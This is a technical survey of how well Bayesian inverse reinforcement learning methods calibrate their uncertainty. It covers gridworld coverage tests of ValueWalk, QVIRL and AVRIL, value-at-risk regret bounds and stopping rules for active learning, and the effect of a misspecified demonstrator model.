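Testing differences directly is usually clearer. On the grid, unlimited demonstrations and a known β determine the difference in reward between any two squares, and a user learns how much better one square is than another. When the reward also depends on the action, shaping can change the difference between the immediate rewards of two actions, because they lead to different states. The data then determine only the difference between the actions' Q-values.

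Normalised weights are common when the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the colour of a square. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* requires the absolute values of the weights to sum to 1, which fixes the scale and excludes only the reward that is 0 everywhere. The experimenter must rescale the true weights in the same way before counting hits. In the table, the learner divides each posterior draw by the sum of its absolute values. The interval for left still misses the true value, because normalising leaves the level unknown.

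Normalising also makes intervals look precise before any demonstrations are observed. With eight features and a uniform prior over all normalised weights, 90% of the prior probability for any one weight is between −0.28 and 0.28. With 64 features, the range is −0.04 to 0.04. Coverage of normalised weights is therefore informative only about the relative importance of features, and only if the intervals are clearly narrower than these ranges.

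Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, use a different normalisation, in which rewards are non-negative and sum to 1 over all state-action pairs. They point out that this allows a constant reward, under which every policy is optimal. On the three-by-three grid, that reward would be 1/36 for every pair. A Boltzmann likelihood can still count against it.

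Action probabilities need no normalisation, because they stay the same under shaping and under any change to β and the reward that preserves their product. With unlimited data, one can learn them in every state the demonstrator visits and compare the predictions with real people's later choices. But good coverage of action probabilities shows only that the learner can predict behaviour in the same environment. Cao and colleagues note that predicting behaviour in a changed environment may require knowing the specific reward. For the demonstrators they study, observing behaviour under the same reward in two sufficiently different environments, or in suitable cases with two discount factors, determines the reward up to a constant.

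Regret is the return a policy loses compared with the optimal policy. Shaping subtracts Φ(s₀) from the return of both policies, so it leaves regret unchanged, but doubling the reward doubles the regret. To remove this dependence on scale, one can fix the scale of the weights or divide the regret by the gap in return between the optimal policy and a random one, which also doubles when the reward does. *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) computes the normalised regret of the robot's policy under each posterior draw and takes a high quantile as an upper bound.

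The coverage of a bound on a policy's loss is how often the loss stays within the bound, which is usually what a user needs to know before letting a robot use the policy. This coverage applies only to that policy. An approximate posterior that is too narrow can still give a valid bound for a near-optimal policy, but a bound that is much too low for a worse one.

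## Gridworld tests of intervals for the reward itself

Few researchers have counted how often an interval for the reward contains the true reward. The most direct count comes from the 2026 paper by Bajgar and colleagues, who ran three methods on 100 random eight-by-eight gridworlds. The 90% intervals from ValueWalk, which samples from the posterior, contained the true reward in 88.8% of squares. The figure was 90.1% for QVIRL, a faster approximation, and 52.1% for AVRIL, the older approximation by Chan and van der Schaar.

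### The test and its results

In each world, the demonstrator can step in four directions or stay put, and a random action replaces the chosen one with probability 10%. The reward depends only on the square and is drawn from a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation 3. The discount factor is 0.9. The demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational with β = 2 and gives five demonstrations of at most five steps each. The learner is given the map, the probability of a random action, the prior and β.

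| Method | True reward in 90% interval | True action probability in 90% interval | Log density of true reward | Distance to ValueWalk's rewards | Distance to ValueWalk's predicted actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk | 88.8% | 91.0% | −2.43 | 0 | 0 |
| QVIRL | 90.1% | 91.3% | −2.44 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| AVRIL | 52.1% | 72.7% | −7.57 | 1.70 | 0.25 |

The standard errors of the coverage rates are between 0.3 and 0.6 percentage points, too small for chance to explain AVRIL's shortfall. ValueWalk is the reference in the last two columns because it samples from the exact posterior if run for long enough.

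The prior alone would also have 90% coverage here, so QVIRL's 90.1% doesn't show that it learned anything. The policies are better evidence of learning. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the optimal policy 100, the policy that is best for QVIRL's average reward scored 71 under the true reward. ValueWalk's scored 75 and AVRIL's scored −22, worse than random. Some of QVIRL's 71 may come from the map, since about half the squares that end an episode are among the best in their world, but the demonstrations probably account for much of it.

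### From Q-values to a distribution over rewards

All three methods start from Q-values and derive the rewards from them, which avoids the planning step that makes PolicyWalk so slow.

ValueWalk does this inside a sampler. Since its proposals are Q-values and its prior is about rewards, it has to convert one density into the other. Bajgar and colleagues derive the conversion in their 2024 paper:

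$$p_Q(Q) = p_R\big((I-\gamma \bar P)\,Q\big)\,\det(I-\gamma \bar P)$$

Here P̄ holds the probabilities of moving from one state-action pair to the next under the policy that is optimal for Q. The determinant corrects for the way the conversion stretches some regions of the space and squeezes others. In practice, leaving it out made no significant difference to their samples. The calculation is also smooth enough to give a gradient, which lets the sampler take long steps towards plausible values instead of small random ones.

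QVIRL replaces sampling with optimisation. It assumes that the optimal Q-values have a joint normal distribution and adjusts the means, standard deviations and correlations until the distribution explains the demonstrations without straying too far from the prior. The difficulty is that a state's value is the maximum of several Q-values, and the maximum of normal variables isn't normal. QVIRL uses a method published by Charles Clark in 1961, which takes the maximum of two variables at a time and substitutes a normal distribution with the same mean and variance. The variance of a reward is then

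$$\mathrm{Var}(R) = \mathrm{Var}(Q) - 2\gamma\,\mathrm{Cov}(Q,V') + \gamma^2\,\mathrm{Var}(V')$$

where V′ is the value of the next state, supposing for simplicity that the action always leads to the same one. If Q and V′ each have a standard deviation of 4 and a correlation of 0.5, the reward has a standard deviation of 3.8. QVIRL's uncertainty about the reward therefore comes directly from its uncertainty about the Q-values.

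### Why AVRIL is overconfident

AVRIL learns a single estimate of the Q-values, with no uncertainty attached. One complete set of optimal Q-values corresponds to exactly one reward function, so a strict link between the two would leave the reward with no uncertainty at all. AVRIL's intervals have some width only because it allows the link to be loose. Chan and van der Schaar train the two parts together to maximise

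$$\sum_{(s,a)} \Big[\log \pi_Q(a \mid s) \;-\; \mathrm{KL}\big(q(R)\,\|\,p(R)\big) \;+\; \lambda \log q\big(Q(s,a)-\gamma Q(s',a')\big)\Big]$$

The first term favours Q-values that predict the demonstrator's actions. The second penalises a reward distribution q that is far from the prior. The third, weighted by λ, makes q assign high density to the reward that the Q-values imply.

A small calculation shows what λ does to the width. Take one square with a normal prior of mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and suppose that the mean of q already equals the reward implied by the Q-values. The terms that still depend on the variance σ² are

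$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1-\lambda)\ln\sigma^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2$$

and the maximum is at σ² = 1 − λ. With λ near 0 the distribution is as wide as the prior, and at λ = 1 it collapses to a point. The number of demonstrations doesn't appear in the result. A square that the demonstrator crossed twenty times and a square it never approached can end up with the same width, which a Bayesian posterior would almost never give them.

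In a grid with five actions, every action can add its own λ term for the same square. If the prior term counts only once, the variance is 1 − 5λ and collapses at λ = 0.2. This simplified count may not match the program exactly, but it gives about the right λ for the collapse. On a three-by-three grid with a prior standard deviation of 66, Bajgar and colleagues set λ to 0.2 and found standard deviations below 0.2 in five of the nine squares, where the sampled posterior had standard deviations between 40 and 64. On the same grid, λ = 0.1 roughly returned the prior, and λ = 0.5 collapsed eight squares.

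The 100-world results also suggest that some squares collapsed and others didn't. If AVRIL had narrowed every interval by the same factor, 52% coverage would go with a log density of about −3.9, assuming normal errors about as large as the prior's spread. The measured −7.57 is much worse. A mixture fits both numbers: if two-fifths of the squares keep the prior's standard deviation of 3 and the rest shrink to 0.66, coverage is 52% and the log density is −7.6. (Other mixtures would fit too.)

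Returning the prior unchanged would have beaten AVRIL on every measure of the reward distribution. It would have had 90% coverage, a log density of −2.52, and a distance to ValueWalk's rewards of at most about 1.25. The last figure follows from Talagrand's inequality, which limits how far a posterior can be from a normal prior when the data carry little information. Bajgar and colleagues chose λ to minimise this distance on ten separate worlds. A small enough λ makes AVRIL return the prior, so they evidently didn't try one that small. The 52.1% is the result for one setting of AVRIL, and a lower λ would have raised it without making AVRIL a better method.

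This kind of overconfidence can change what a robot does. In another small example from the same paper, the learner knows every reward except that of one square, which lies on a shortcut to the goal. Under QVIRL's average reward, the shortcut is worth 8.0 and the detour 5.2. A cautious robot that subtracts two standard deviations values the shortcut at 2.7, so it takes the detour. If the standard deviation were half as large, the robot would value the shortcut at about 5.3 and take it.

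### ValueWalk's small shortfall

ValueWalk should be the best calibrated of the three, but its coverage of 88.8% is 1.2 points below the nominal 90%. The gap is three standard errors, which would occur by chance in about 0.3% of such tests, so it is probably real. Small errors in an approximation can widen its intervals and offset a shortfall in coverage, so QVIRL's 90.1% doesn't show that it is the more accurate method.

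The sampling may be one cause. Bajgar and colleagues took 5,000 draws per world, but the effective sample may be much smaller. With about 150 effective draws, the expected coverage of a nominal 90% interval is 88.8%. The 2024 version of ValueWalk also replaces the maximum over Q-values with a smooth approximation, which could add a small error.

Another possible cause is the mismatch described earlier. The prior ignores that the best 10% of squares in each world end the episode, along with a random tenth of all squares. If the demonstrations gave no information about the rewards, each interval would run from −5.9 to 3.9, and about half of the best squares have rewards above 3.9. Coverage would then be about 71% on the squares that end an episode and 94% on the others, but still 90% overall. The mismatch can therefore lower overall coverage only through squares whose rewards the demonstrations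 give some information about.

One result suggests that this happens. In a matched test, a policy's expected return under the exact posterior should equal its true return on average. On a scale where the true optimum is 100, the expected return of ValueWalk's policy under its own posterior was 112, but its true return was 75. Scaling the returns separately in each world distorts this comparison somewhat, but probably not by 37 points.

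More likely, the learner overestimates the reward of squares where the demonstrator stays put. The best 10% of squares end the episode, so such a square can't be among them, and its reward is at most about 2.8 in a typical world. The learner isn't given this limit, so it assigns some probability to higher rewards. When γ is 0.9, staying on a square forever is worth ten times its reward, so overestimating the reward by 1 adds 10 to the expected return.

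About 19% of the squares end the episode whatever the demonstrator does there. All five actions are then equally good, and each has a probability of 20% under every possible reward, so the intervals for action probabilities on these squares always contain the true value. If ValueWalk's 91.0% coverage of action probabilities includes these squares, its coverage on the remaining squares is (91.0 − 19) / 0.81, or 88.9%, which falls short by almost the same amount as its coverage of the rewards. This would be consistent with the first explanation, because too few effective draws should lower both rates.

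Both causes may contribute. One could separate them by choosing the terminal squares without regard to reward and rerunning the same chains. If coverage rose to 90%, the old layout caused the shortfall, and if it stayed at 88.8%, the sampler did. A shortfall of one point hardly matters to someone using the intervals. The possible gap in coverage between terminal squares and the rest matters more, because terminal squares include most of the goals a demonstrator might be heading for, and the published rate would hide the gap by averaging over all 64 squares.

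### The three-by-three grid of 2024

The 2024 ValueWalk paper used the hand-designed grid described earlier, with a goal worth 10 in the top right corner and an obstacle worth −30 beside it. The demonstrator started in the top left corner, and the episode ended at the goal. The learner saw 50 demonstrated steps, and its prior for each square's reward had a standard deviation of 10.

Bajgar and colleagues took a million draws with PolicyWalk, whose successive draws are strongly correlated, and 1,000 with ValueWalk. The two sets of samples matched for all nine rewards. This is good evidence that the samplers work, because PolicyWalk computes Q-values from rewards and ValueWalk computes rewards from Q-values, so a programming error in either would probably have made the samples differ. The comparison can't reveal an error in the prior or the demonstrator model, because the two methods share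 both.

The posterior was concentrated around the true reward in most squares, but in the top right corner it included both positive and mildly negative values. A demonstrator might go there to collect a reward or to escape from somewhere worse. If every other square had a reward of −5, wandering forever would give a discounted total of −50, so even an exit with a reward of −3 would be much better. Fifty steps of behaviour couldn't rule this out, so the interval should be wide.

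The demonstrator avoids the obstacle, so the posterior puts almost all its probability on the obstacle having a lower reward than the two squares below it. How much lower is harder to learn, because once the detour is clearly better, lowering the obstacle's reward further changes the behaviour very little. If the demonstrations showed only that the reward is below −5, the exact 90% interval would run from about −22 to −5.4 and miss the true value of −30, even with no error in the computation.

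Counting hits over the nine squares wouldn't measure coverage either. Even if the squares were independent, a method with true coverage of 90% would get at least eight hits 77% of the time, and one with true coverage of 80% would 44% of the time. Some of the rewards are tightly correlated, which makes the count even less informative.

A single world can still reveal a large error. AVRIL's distributions on this grid were so narrow that the true rewards of both the goal and the obstacle were extremely improbable under them. The original version also rated the obstacle no worse than most other squares, because it learns only about squares in the demonstrations and the demonstrator never stepped on the obstacle. A version that used the map corrected the second error.

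### Concentration near the truth

Most other tests with a known reward measure how close the posterior comes to the truth, which is a different property from coverage. Suppose a program always reports a posterior with the correct mean but half the correct standard deviation. Its posterior still converges to the truth with more data, but its 90% intervals contain the truth only 59% of the time, however many demonstrations it has seen.

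*KD-BIRL* (Mandyam, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses kernel density estimation, rather than a Boltzmann rule, to estimate how probable an action is under a candidate reward. The method needs a set of training tasks with known rewards and recorded behaviour, and it gives more weight to tasks whose rewards are closer to the candidate. The paper proves that, as both the training data and the new demonstrations grow without limit, the posterior concentrates on the set of rewards that produce the same behaviour as the true one, provided the training rewards cover the whole space of possible rewards. The theorem gives no rate of concentration and no guarantee for intervals computed from a finite amount of data.

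Mandyam and colleagues' gridworld experiments are far from that limit. On a two-by-two grid, with one rewarding square and training tasks for two other rewards, the posterior was more concentrated around the true reward than those of AVRIL and the original Bayesian method. On a five-by-five grid with three training tasks, the average of the posterior would send an agent to the correct corner, but it gave some other squares the wrong reward. With so few known rewards, the estimated likelihood for most candidates blends behaviour from quite different tasks, and intervals based on it could easily be inaccurate. On a ten-by-ten grid, they reduced the unknowns to two weights, one for each coordinate, and recovered their signs and relative sizes. They evaluate the method by plotting the posteriors and, in a medical simulation, by measuring regret, neither of which gives a coverage rate.

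*PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) comes closer to a usable design. It uses random eight-by-eight worlds with β = 2 and rewards drawn from the prior, and it lets the learner choose where to watch the demonstrator. It scores the learner by its regret and by the entropy, or spread, of its posterior. A posterior concentrated on the wrong reward also has low entropy, so entropy can't replace a count of how often the intervals contain the true reward. Each experiment used 16 worlds. If the intervals for squares in the same world tended to hit or miss together, a coverage rate from 16 worlds could have a standard error of up to 7.5 points, which is small enough to detect AVRIL's shortfall but too large to detect ValueWalk's.

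Other tests compare uncertainty with the truth by eye. Chan and van der Schaar show maps of one gridworld in which AVRIL's standard deviation is largest where the demonstrator rarely went. Those are plausible places for uncertainty, but the maps can't show whether it is large enough. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Collective Animal Movement* (Schafer, Wikle and Hooten, 2020) simulates 200 animals that try to move in the same direction as their neighbours, and plots 95% intervals for the long-run penalty for being out of line beside the true values. Sampling gave wider intervals than a variational approximation, the type of method AVRIL and QVIRL use. This fits the usual worry that such approximations are too narrow, although QVIRL's result shows that they don't have to be.

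Researchers routinely test intervals that don't use a prior by counting how often they contain the true value across many simulated data sets. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) did this with 95% intervals for the value of a policy, not for the reward itself, using 300 data sets for each design. With 10,000 observations, coverage was 97.0% for a fixed policy and 94.3% for a policy that adapts to a changed problem. With less data, coverage was somewhat below 95%.

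Of these tests, only the 100-world comparison has a coverage rate for the reward, and its simulated walkers follow exactly the rule that the learner assumes. QVIRL's 90.1% therefore applies to walkers with β = 2. If the walkers behaved differently, agreement with ValueWalk wouldn't show that QVIRL's intervals were right, because both methods assume the same rule. QVIRL could match ValueWalk's posterior perfectly while both methods' intervals missed the true reward in the same squares.

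## Tests of regret bounds, with perfect and noisy demonstrators

In *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Daniel Brown and Scott Niekum propose the value-at-risk bound, an upper limit on a policy's regret. They count how often the bound holds, first with demonstrators who make no mistakes and then with ones who sometimes act at random.

### How the bound works

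The learner has some demonstrations and a policy π to judge, usually the optimal policy for the most probable reward. It then does the following.

1. Draw N rewards from the reward posterior.
2. For each drawn reward $R_i$, compute the policy's regret, $Z_i = V^*_{R_i} - V^{\pi}_{R_i}$, where V stands for expected return and the star marks the optimal policy.
3. Sort the N regrets from smallest to largest.
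4. Choose a level α, such as 0.95, and report the k-th smallest regret, where

$$k = \left\lceil N\alpha + 1.645\sqrt{N\alpha(1-\alpha)} - \tfrac{1}{2} \right\rceil$$

With k = Nα, the result would be the α-quantile of the sampled regrets, which financial analysts call the value-at-risk. If b is the exact 0.95 quantile, the posterior probability that the regret is at most b is at least 95%. The range from 0 to b is therefore a one-sided credible interval, so the proof that exact credible intervals have the right coverage applies to it. In a matched test, b is at least as large as the true regret in at least 95% of trials.

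The square-root term allows for sampling error. The sample quantile can fall below the posterior quantile by chance, so the term moves the bound up the sorted list of regrets until the probability that the bound is too low in this way is about 5%. Brown and Niekum run their sampler for 10,000 steps, discard the first 100 and keep every 20th, which leaves 495 draws. For α = 0.95, the plain quantile is the 471st smallest regret, and the formula picks the 478th. If the draws are independent, the true regret is equally likely to take any of 496 positions among them, so the bound holds in at least 478/496, or 96.4%, of matched trials. With 10,000 draws, the figure would be 95.4%.

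This extra margin does not protect against a wrong prior or demonstrator model. It is also calculated as if the draws were independent. Each proposal typically changes a weight by only a few hundredths, so even draws 20 steps apart may be similar, which would lower the coverage.

Even a correct bound doesn't limit how bad the remaining cases are. Suppose the posterior assigns 96% probability to a regret of 0.1 and 4% to a regret of 8. The 0.95 bound is 0.1, but the average regret in the worst 5% of cases is 6.4. Brown and Niekum note that their method could report this average, called the conditional value-at-risk, instead of the bound.

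### Perfect demonstrators

The main test uses 200 random nine-by-nine worlds. Each square has one of eight features, such as a type of terrain, and the reward of a square is the weight of its feature. The true weights are random, with absolute values that sum to 1, and the learner's prior is uniform over all such weights. Moves go in the intended direction 70% of the time and sideways otherwise, and γ is 0.9. The demonstrator follows an optimal policy for 100 steps from one of nine starting squares. The learner's rationality coefficient, c, is 100. At this value its model still allows for occasional mistakes between actions of nearly equal value, so it matches the demonstrator closely but not exactly.

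Brown and Niekum define accuracy as the share of worlds in which the bound exceeds the true regret, which is the coverage of the one-sided interval. They also measure tightness, because an enormous bound would always be accurate. They compare their bound with two others. The first is a worst-case bound, calculated as if the reward depended only on the feature on which the policy and the demonstrator differ most. It always held but was much looser than theirs. The second is an older bound by Umar Syed and Robert Schapire, derived from how fast averages over demonstrations converge.

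The comparison with the older bound uses a policy from the Projection algorithm, which is designed to match how often the demonstrator encounters each feature. The table gives the average bound after one, five and nine demonstrations.

| Bound | 1 demonstration | 5 demonstrations | 9 demonstrations | Share of bounds that held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 value-at-risk | 0.94 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 98% |
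| 0.99 value-at-risk | 1.14 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 100% |
| Syed and Schapire | 142.59 | 63.77 | 47.53 | 100% |

The rewards of two squares in these worlds can differ by at most 1, so no policy can lose more than 10 in total. The older bound is therefore uninformative until there are about 200 demonstrations. Brown and Niekum calculate that it would need 23,146 to match the value-at-risk bound after one. (The formula in their appendix gives about 11,800, which would be just as impractical.)

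The 98% is what one would expect from a correct bound. The extra margin alone raises the expected rate to 96.4%, and with 200 worlds the standard error is about 1 point. Some of the successes are trivial, because any bound holds for a policy with no regret. For example, if the policy were perfect in 80% of the worlds, a 2% overall failure rate would mean that the bound failed for 10% of the imperfect policies.

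In another experiment, Brown and Niekum varied the quality of the policy directly, by taking the optimal policy for the true reward and making it choose a wrong action in up to 64 of the 81 squares. After nine demonstrations, the bounds held in more than 95% of worlds, even with 64 wrong actions. After one demonstration, coverage fell as the number of wrong actions grew, except for the very conservative 0.99 bound.

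That fall doesn't necessarily mean the posterior is wrong. The coverage proof requires the policy to depend only on what the learner has seen, but here the experimenter builds it from the true reward. An unaltered optimal policy has no regret, so its bound can't fail, while a sabotaged policy does badly specifically under the true reward. The learner can also be far too pessimistic about a policy chosen this way. In Bajgar and colleagues' 2026 gridworlds, the policy that was optimal for the true reward performed poorly under the posterior because it didn't avoid squares the learner was unsure about.

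The bound can also rank policies when there is no true reward to check it against. In a driving simulator, after one demonstration of safe driving, the average bound was 0.85 for a policy that avoided other cars, 1.09 for one that ignored them and 2.44 for one that tried to hit them. The worst-case bound, however, ranked the safe policy last.

### Random mistakes

In the noise test, the demonstrator took an optimal action with probability 80% and a random one with probability 20% at every step. Brown and Niekum again used 200 worlds and varied the learner's c. For c between 1 and 10, the 0.95 bound was highly accurate and tighter than the worst-case bound. At c = 50, it often underestimated the true regret.

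Earlier researchers had used values of c between 25 and 500 for expert demonstrators, so 50 is not unusual. Eight weights whose absolute values sum to 1 have an average size of 1/8, so c = 50 is comparable to β ≈ 6 when rewards are about 1. The range that worked corresponds to β between about 0.1 and 1.3.

A learner that is free to choose the scale of the rewards can compensate for a c that is too high by inferring smaller rewards. Fixing the length of the weights rules this out. Suppose the demonstrator chooses between left and right, with true weights of −0.5 and 0.5. It goes right in 90 of 100 choices, because 20% of its choices are random and half of those happen to be right. With c = 50, a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator would choose like this if the two rewards differed by

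$$\frac{\ln(90/10)}{50} \approx 0.044$$

If the scale were free, the learner could infer −0.022 and 0.022, which are the true weights shrunk by the same factor. These don't have the required length, so the learner infers something like 0.478 and 0.522 instead, which makes both options look good and almost equal. If the robot's policy goes left, the learner's 95% bound on the policy's regret is about 0.06, but the true regret is 1.

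The same thing can happen with eight features. When all the weights are close to 1/8, a mistake by either the demonstrator or the robot loses little reward. Moving towards such weights lets the learner explain the demonstrator's random actions, but it also lowers the bound on the robot's regret.

Dividing the regret by the gap in return between the optimal policy and a random one would fix the two-action example, because going left loses twice this gap under both the true and the inferred weights. It would only partly fix the problem in a larger world, because random actions don't follow the Boltzmann rule for any value of c. With four actions, the demonstrator takes the best one 85% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time, however much return they lose. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator would produce these odds with c = 28 if a mistake loses 0.1, but with c = 2.8 if it loses 1.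 At c = 50, a mistake that loses 0.2 should be about 22,000 times rarer than the best action, but it is only 17 times rarer, so a few such mistakes can outweigh many correct actions.

Brown and Niekum's program probably makes this worse by removing repeated state-action pairs from the demonstrations, which they did because the likelihood was sensitive to pairs that occur very often. Little is lost with a perfect demonstrator. But if a noisy demonstrator passes through a square 20 times, it takes the best action about 17 times and each other action about once. After the duplicates are removed, the best action counts once, and on average about two of the three wrong actions also count once each, so the data no longer contain the evidence that the wrong actions were rare.

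Someone who has to guess c should therefore guess low. As c approaches 0, the demonstrations lose their influence on the learner and its bound approaches the one given by the prior alone, so a low guess usually loosens the bound and increases the number of demonstrations needed. Brown and Niekum leave tuning c for a particular demonstrator to future work.

### Stopping when the bound is low enough

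A robot can also use the bound to decide when it has seen enough demonstrations. In *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019) let a robot ask for a demonstration in the state where its bound is highest, and stop when the highest bound falls below a threshold.

The coverage guarantee still holds when the robot chooses its questions and stops early, because both decisions depend only on what it has already seen. If the model is right and the 0.95 bound is below the threshold, the posterior probability that the regret is acceptable is at least 95%, whatever led the robot to stop. So at least 95% of stops should be correct. Sampling error is more of a problem, because a robot that checks after every demonstration has many chances to get a bound that is too low by luck.

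Brown and colleagues test their method on a table-setting task, with simulated demonstrations and known rewards. Over 100 trials, the average 0.95 bound on the robot's placement error was higher than the average of its worst actual error. Comparing averages doesn't give a coverage rate. If the actual error were always 4 and the bound were 10 in half the trials and 1 in the other half, the average bound would be 5.5, but half the bounds would fail.

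The threshold also needs meaningful units. Brown and colleagues suggest dividing the regret by the optimal return, but adding the same amount to every reward changes this percentage. On the three-by-three grid, a policy that loses 0.5 out of a possible 10 loses 5%. If every square's reward rises by 1, the optimal return becomes 20 and the same policy loses 2.5%. In *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Tu Trinh, Haoyu Chen and Daniel Brown divide by the difference in return between the optimal policy and a random one, which stays the same when every reward rises equally. A normalised regret of 0.3 then means that the policy loses 30% of what an optimal policy gains over a random one.

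They first check the bound itself, on five-by-five grids with four features. The robot receives demonstrations one at a time, each consisting of one state and one correct action. The bound was at least as large as the true normalised regret in almost all worlds, and after five or six demonstrations both the bound and its error were close to 0. This tests coverage, but the test is easy towards the end, when most policies probably have little or no regret.

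Their main experiments test the stopping decision, which can be correct when the bound is wrong. The cases below assume a threshold of 0.30.

| True regret | Bound | Robot's decision | Decision correct? | Bound holds? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.25 | Stop | Yes | Yes |
| 0.25 | 0.10 | Stop | Yes | No |
| 0.40 | 0.25 | Stop | No | No |
| 0.25 | 0.45 | Ask for more | No | Yes |

Every wrong stop requires a failed bound, since the true regret is above the threshold and the bound is not. But a program whose bounds are often too low could still have a good stopping record if the true regret was usually far below the threshold. The last row counts as a false negative, although the bound is valid and the robot is only being cautious.

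Trinh and colleagues summarise the decisions with the F1 score, which is the number of correct stops divided by the sum of that number and half the number of errors. If 5% of stops were wrong and there were no false negatives, the score would be 0.974. They test thresholds from 0.1 to 0.5 in four environments: gridworlds, a driving task, Lunar Lander (a spacecraft must land on the Moon) and Lavaworld (a robot must reach a goal smoothly without crossing a pit of lava). The simulated demonstrators are optimal.

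In the gridworld and driving tasks, the value-at-risk rule had an F1 score near 1.00 at every threshold, so fewer than 5% of its stops were wrong. A rule that stops when the robot's policy no longer changes needed somewhat fewer demonstrations in these two tasks, but its F1 score was much lower. Another rule, which holds back some demonstrations and stops when the policy predicts them all correctly, needed more; the value-at-risk rule used at least 25% fewer demonstrations in the same tasks. In Lunar Lander and Lavaworld, the value-at-risk rule needed far fewer demonstrations than either of the other rules, and its F1 score stayed high.

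A variant of the rule sets a minimum improvement over an existing policy instead of a maximum regret. In the gridworld and driving tasks, its F1 score fell from 1.00 when the required improvement was 20% to 0.95 when it was 60%. Trinh and colleagues attribute the decline to false negatives, which occurred because the robot underestimated how good its policy was. A conservative bound can therefore lower the F1 score even if its coverage is excellent.

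Trinh and colleagues also report coverage at the moment of stopping, which stayed high across all thresholds. This is more direct evidence that the bound itself works, though only for demonstrators who always choose an optimal action.

### Noisy demonstrations and real people

In a small experiment, Trinh and colleagues replaced a growing share of the demonstrations with suboptimal ones. The false positive rate stayed below 5% until about 20% of demonstrations were suboptimal, and the F1 score stayed above 95% until about 30% were. The number of demonstrations the robot requested showed no clear trend as the suboptimal share grew, and at higher noise levels the robot stopped too early more often.

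These rates describe decisions, so they can't be compared directly with the coverage in Brown and Niekum's noise test. A 5% false positive rate may also understate how often a robot stops too early, because the rate usually divides the false stops by all the checks at which the policy was still inadequate. If a robot made ten such checks and each had an independent 5% chance of a false stop, it would stop too early in about 40% of runs. Successive checks share most of their demonstrations, so the real figure would be lower, but it could still be well above 5%.

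Trinh and colleagues then asked 11 people to teach the robot in a gridworld and a driving task, with a threshold of 0.3. Participants were given a reward function in the gridworld and wrote their own in the driving task. Their demonstrations were suboptimal 14% of the time in the gridworld and 8% in the driving task. The robot asked for demonstrations in 22% and 25% of states, respectively, compared with 45% to 69% under the rival rules. Participants rated its final policies 4.3 and 4.2 out of 5, slightly higher than the policies learned under the rival rules, but the differences were not statistically significant.

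The robot needed over 60% fewer demonstrations from people than from the simulated demonstrators. Trinh and colleagues suspect that people choose informative states to demonstrate, while the simulation picked states at random. If so, the choice of state is also evidence about the reward. The Boltzmann likelihood leaves out this evidence, so the coverage guarantee wouldn't strictly apply even if every action followed the Boltzmann rule.

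This study could have tested coverage, which ratings do not measure. Each participant worked from a written reward function, so one can calculate the true regret of the final policy and compare it with the robot's bound. With 11 people and two tasks, this would give 22 comparisons and a standard error of about 5 percentage points for a correct 95% bound. That would be enough to detect a badly overconfident bound with human demonstrators, but it would not show how well the method infers preferences that people have never written down.

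### A guarantee for active learning

*PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* formalizes the same idea as a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) target, which a policy meets if its regret under the reward posterior is below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. With ε = δ = 0.1, this is the same as a 0.90 value-at-risk bound of about 0.1. The method requests the demonstrations that are expected to reveal most about where the current policy goes wrong.

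The paper proves an upper bound on the expected number of questions the learner needs to reach this target, if the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational with a known β. The bound is loose. For a ten-by-ten grid with five actions, β = 4 and γ = 0.9, the theorem in the revised version allows about nine trillion questions, but a variant of the method reached the target by question 50 in the experiments. The theorem isn't evidence that the posterior is right, because a learner with the wrong β can reach the target and still have a large true regret.

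The experiments use known rewards. One plot shows the average true regret over 16 random worlds, and another shows the posterior probability that the regret exceeds 0.1. The results don't include how often the true regret was below 0.1 when the learner was 90% sure that it was. Readers can't work this out from the plots, because the true regrets are rescaled separately in each world before averaging.

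The exception is a regret of exactly 0, which rescaling doesn't change. In the ten-by-ten worlds, the average true regret reached 0 by question 50, and since regret is never negative, it was 0 in all 16 worlds. If the learner reached its target in each of them, all 16 of its claims were correct. A method with true coverage of 90% would get all 16 right 19% of the time, and one with coverage of 83% about 5% of the time. The result is evidence against severe overconfidence, but only for perfect policies, whose bounds cannot fail.

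A more demanding test would record the true regret in each world when the learner first signals that it has met its target, since the policy is most likely to have some regret left then. A useful estimate of the coverage rate would need at least a few hundred worlds instead of 16.

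## How a wrong demonstrator model destroys coverage

If the demonstrator doesn't follow the rule the learner assumes, more demonstrations usually make coverage worse. The posterior concentrates around a wrong reward, and its intervals narrow until they exclude the true one.

### The closest-fitting reward

Under the learner's model, every candidate reward r predicts how often the demonstrator will take action a in state s. Call this prediction p(a | s, r) and the demonstrator's actual frequency q(a | s). The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the gap between them:

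$$K(r) = \sum_s w(s) \sum_a q(a \mid s)\,\ln\frac{q(a \mid s)}{p(a \mid s, r)}$$

where w(s) is the share of time the demonstrator spends in state s. K(r) is 0 if the predictions are perfect in every state the demonstrator visits, and positive otherwise. After n actions, the likelihoods of two rewards typically differ by a factor of about

$$\frac{p(D \mid r_1)}{p(D \mid r_2)} \approx e^{\,n\,[K(r_2)-K(r_1)]}$$

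The posterior probability of the reward with the smallest K therefore grows exponentially relative to that of any other reward, and with enough data that reward gets almost all the probability under any prior that doesn't rule it out. If the model is right, the true reward has a K of 0 and no other reward can fit better, but if the model is wrong, another reward often can. Bochkina (2022), in *Bernstein - von Mises theorem and misspecified models*, reviews the theorems behind this argument and notes that the best-fitting value can differ from the one a researcher wants to know.

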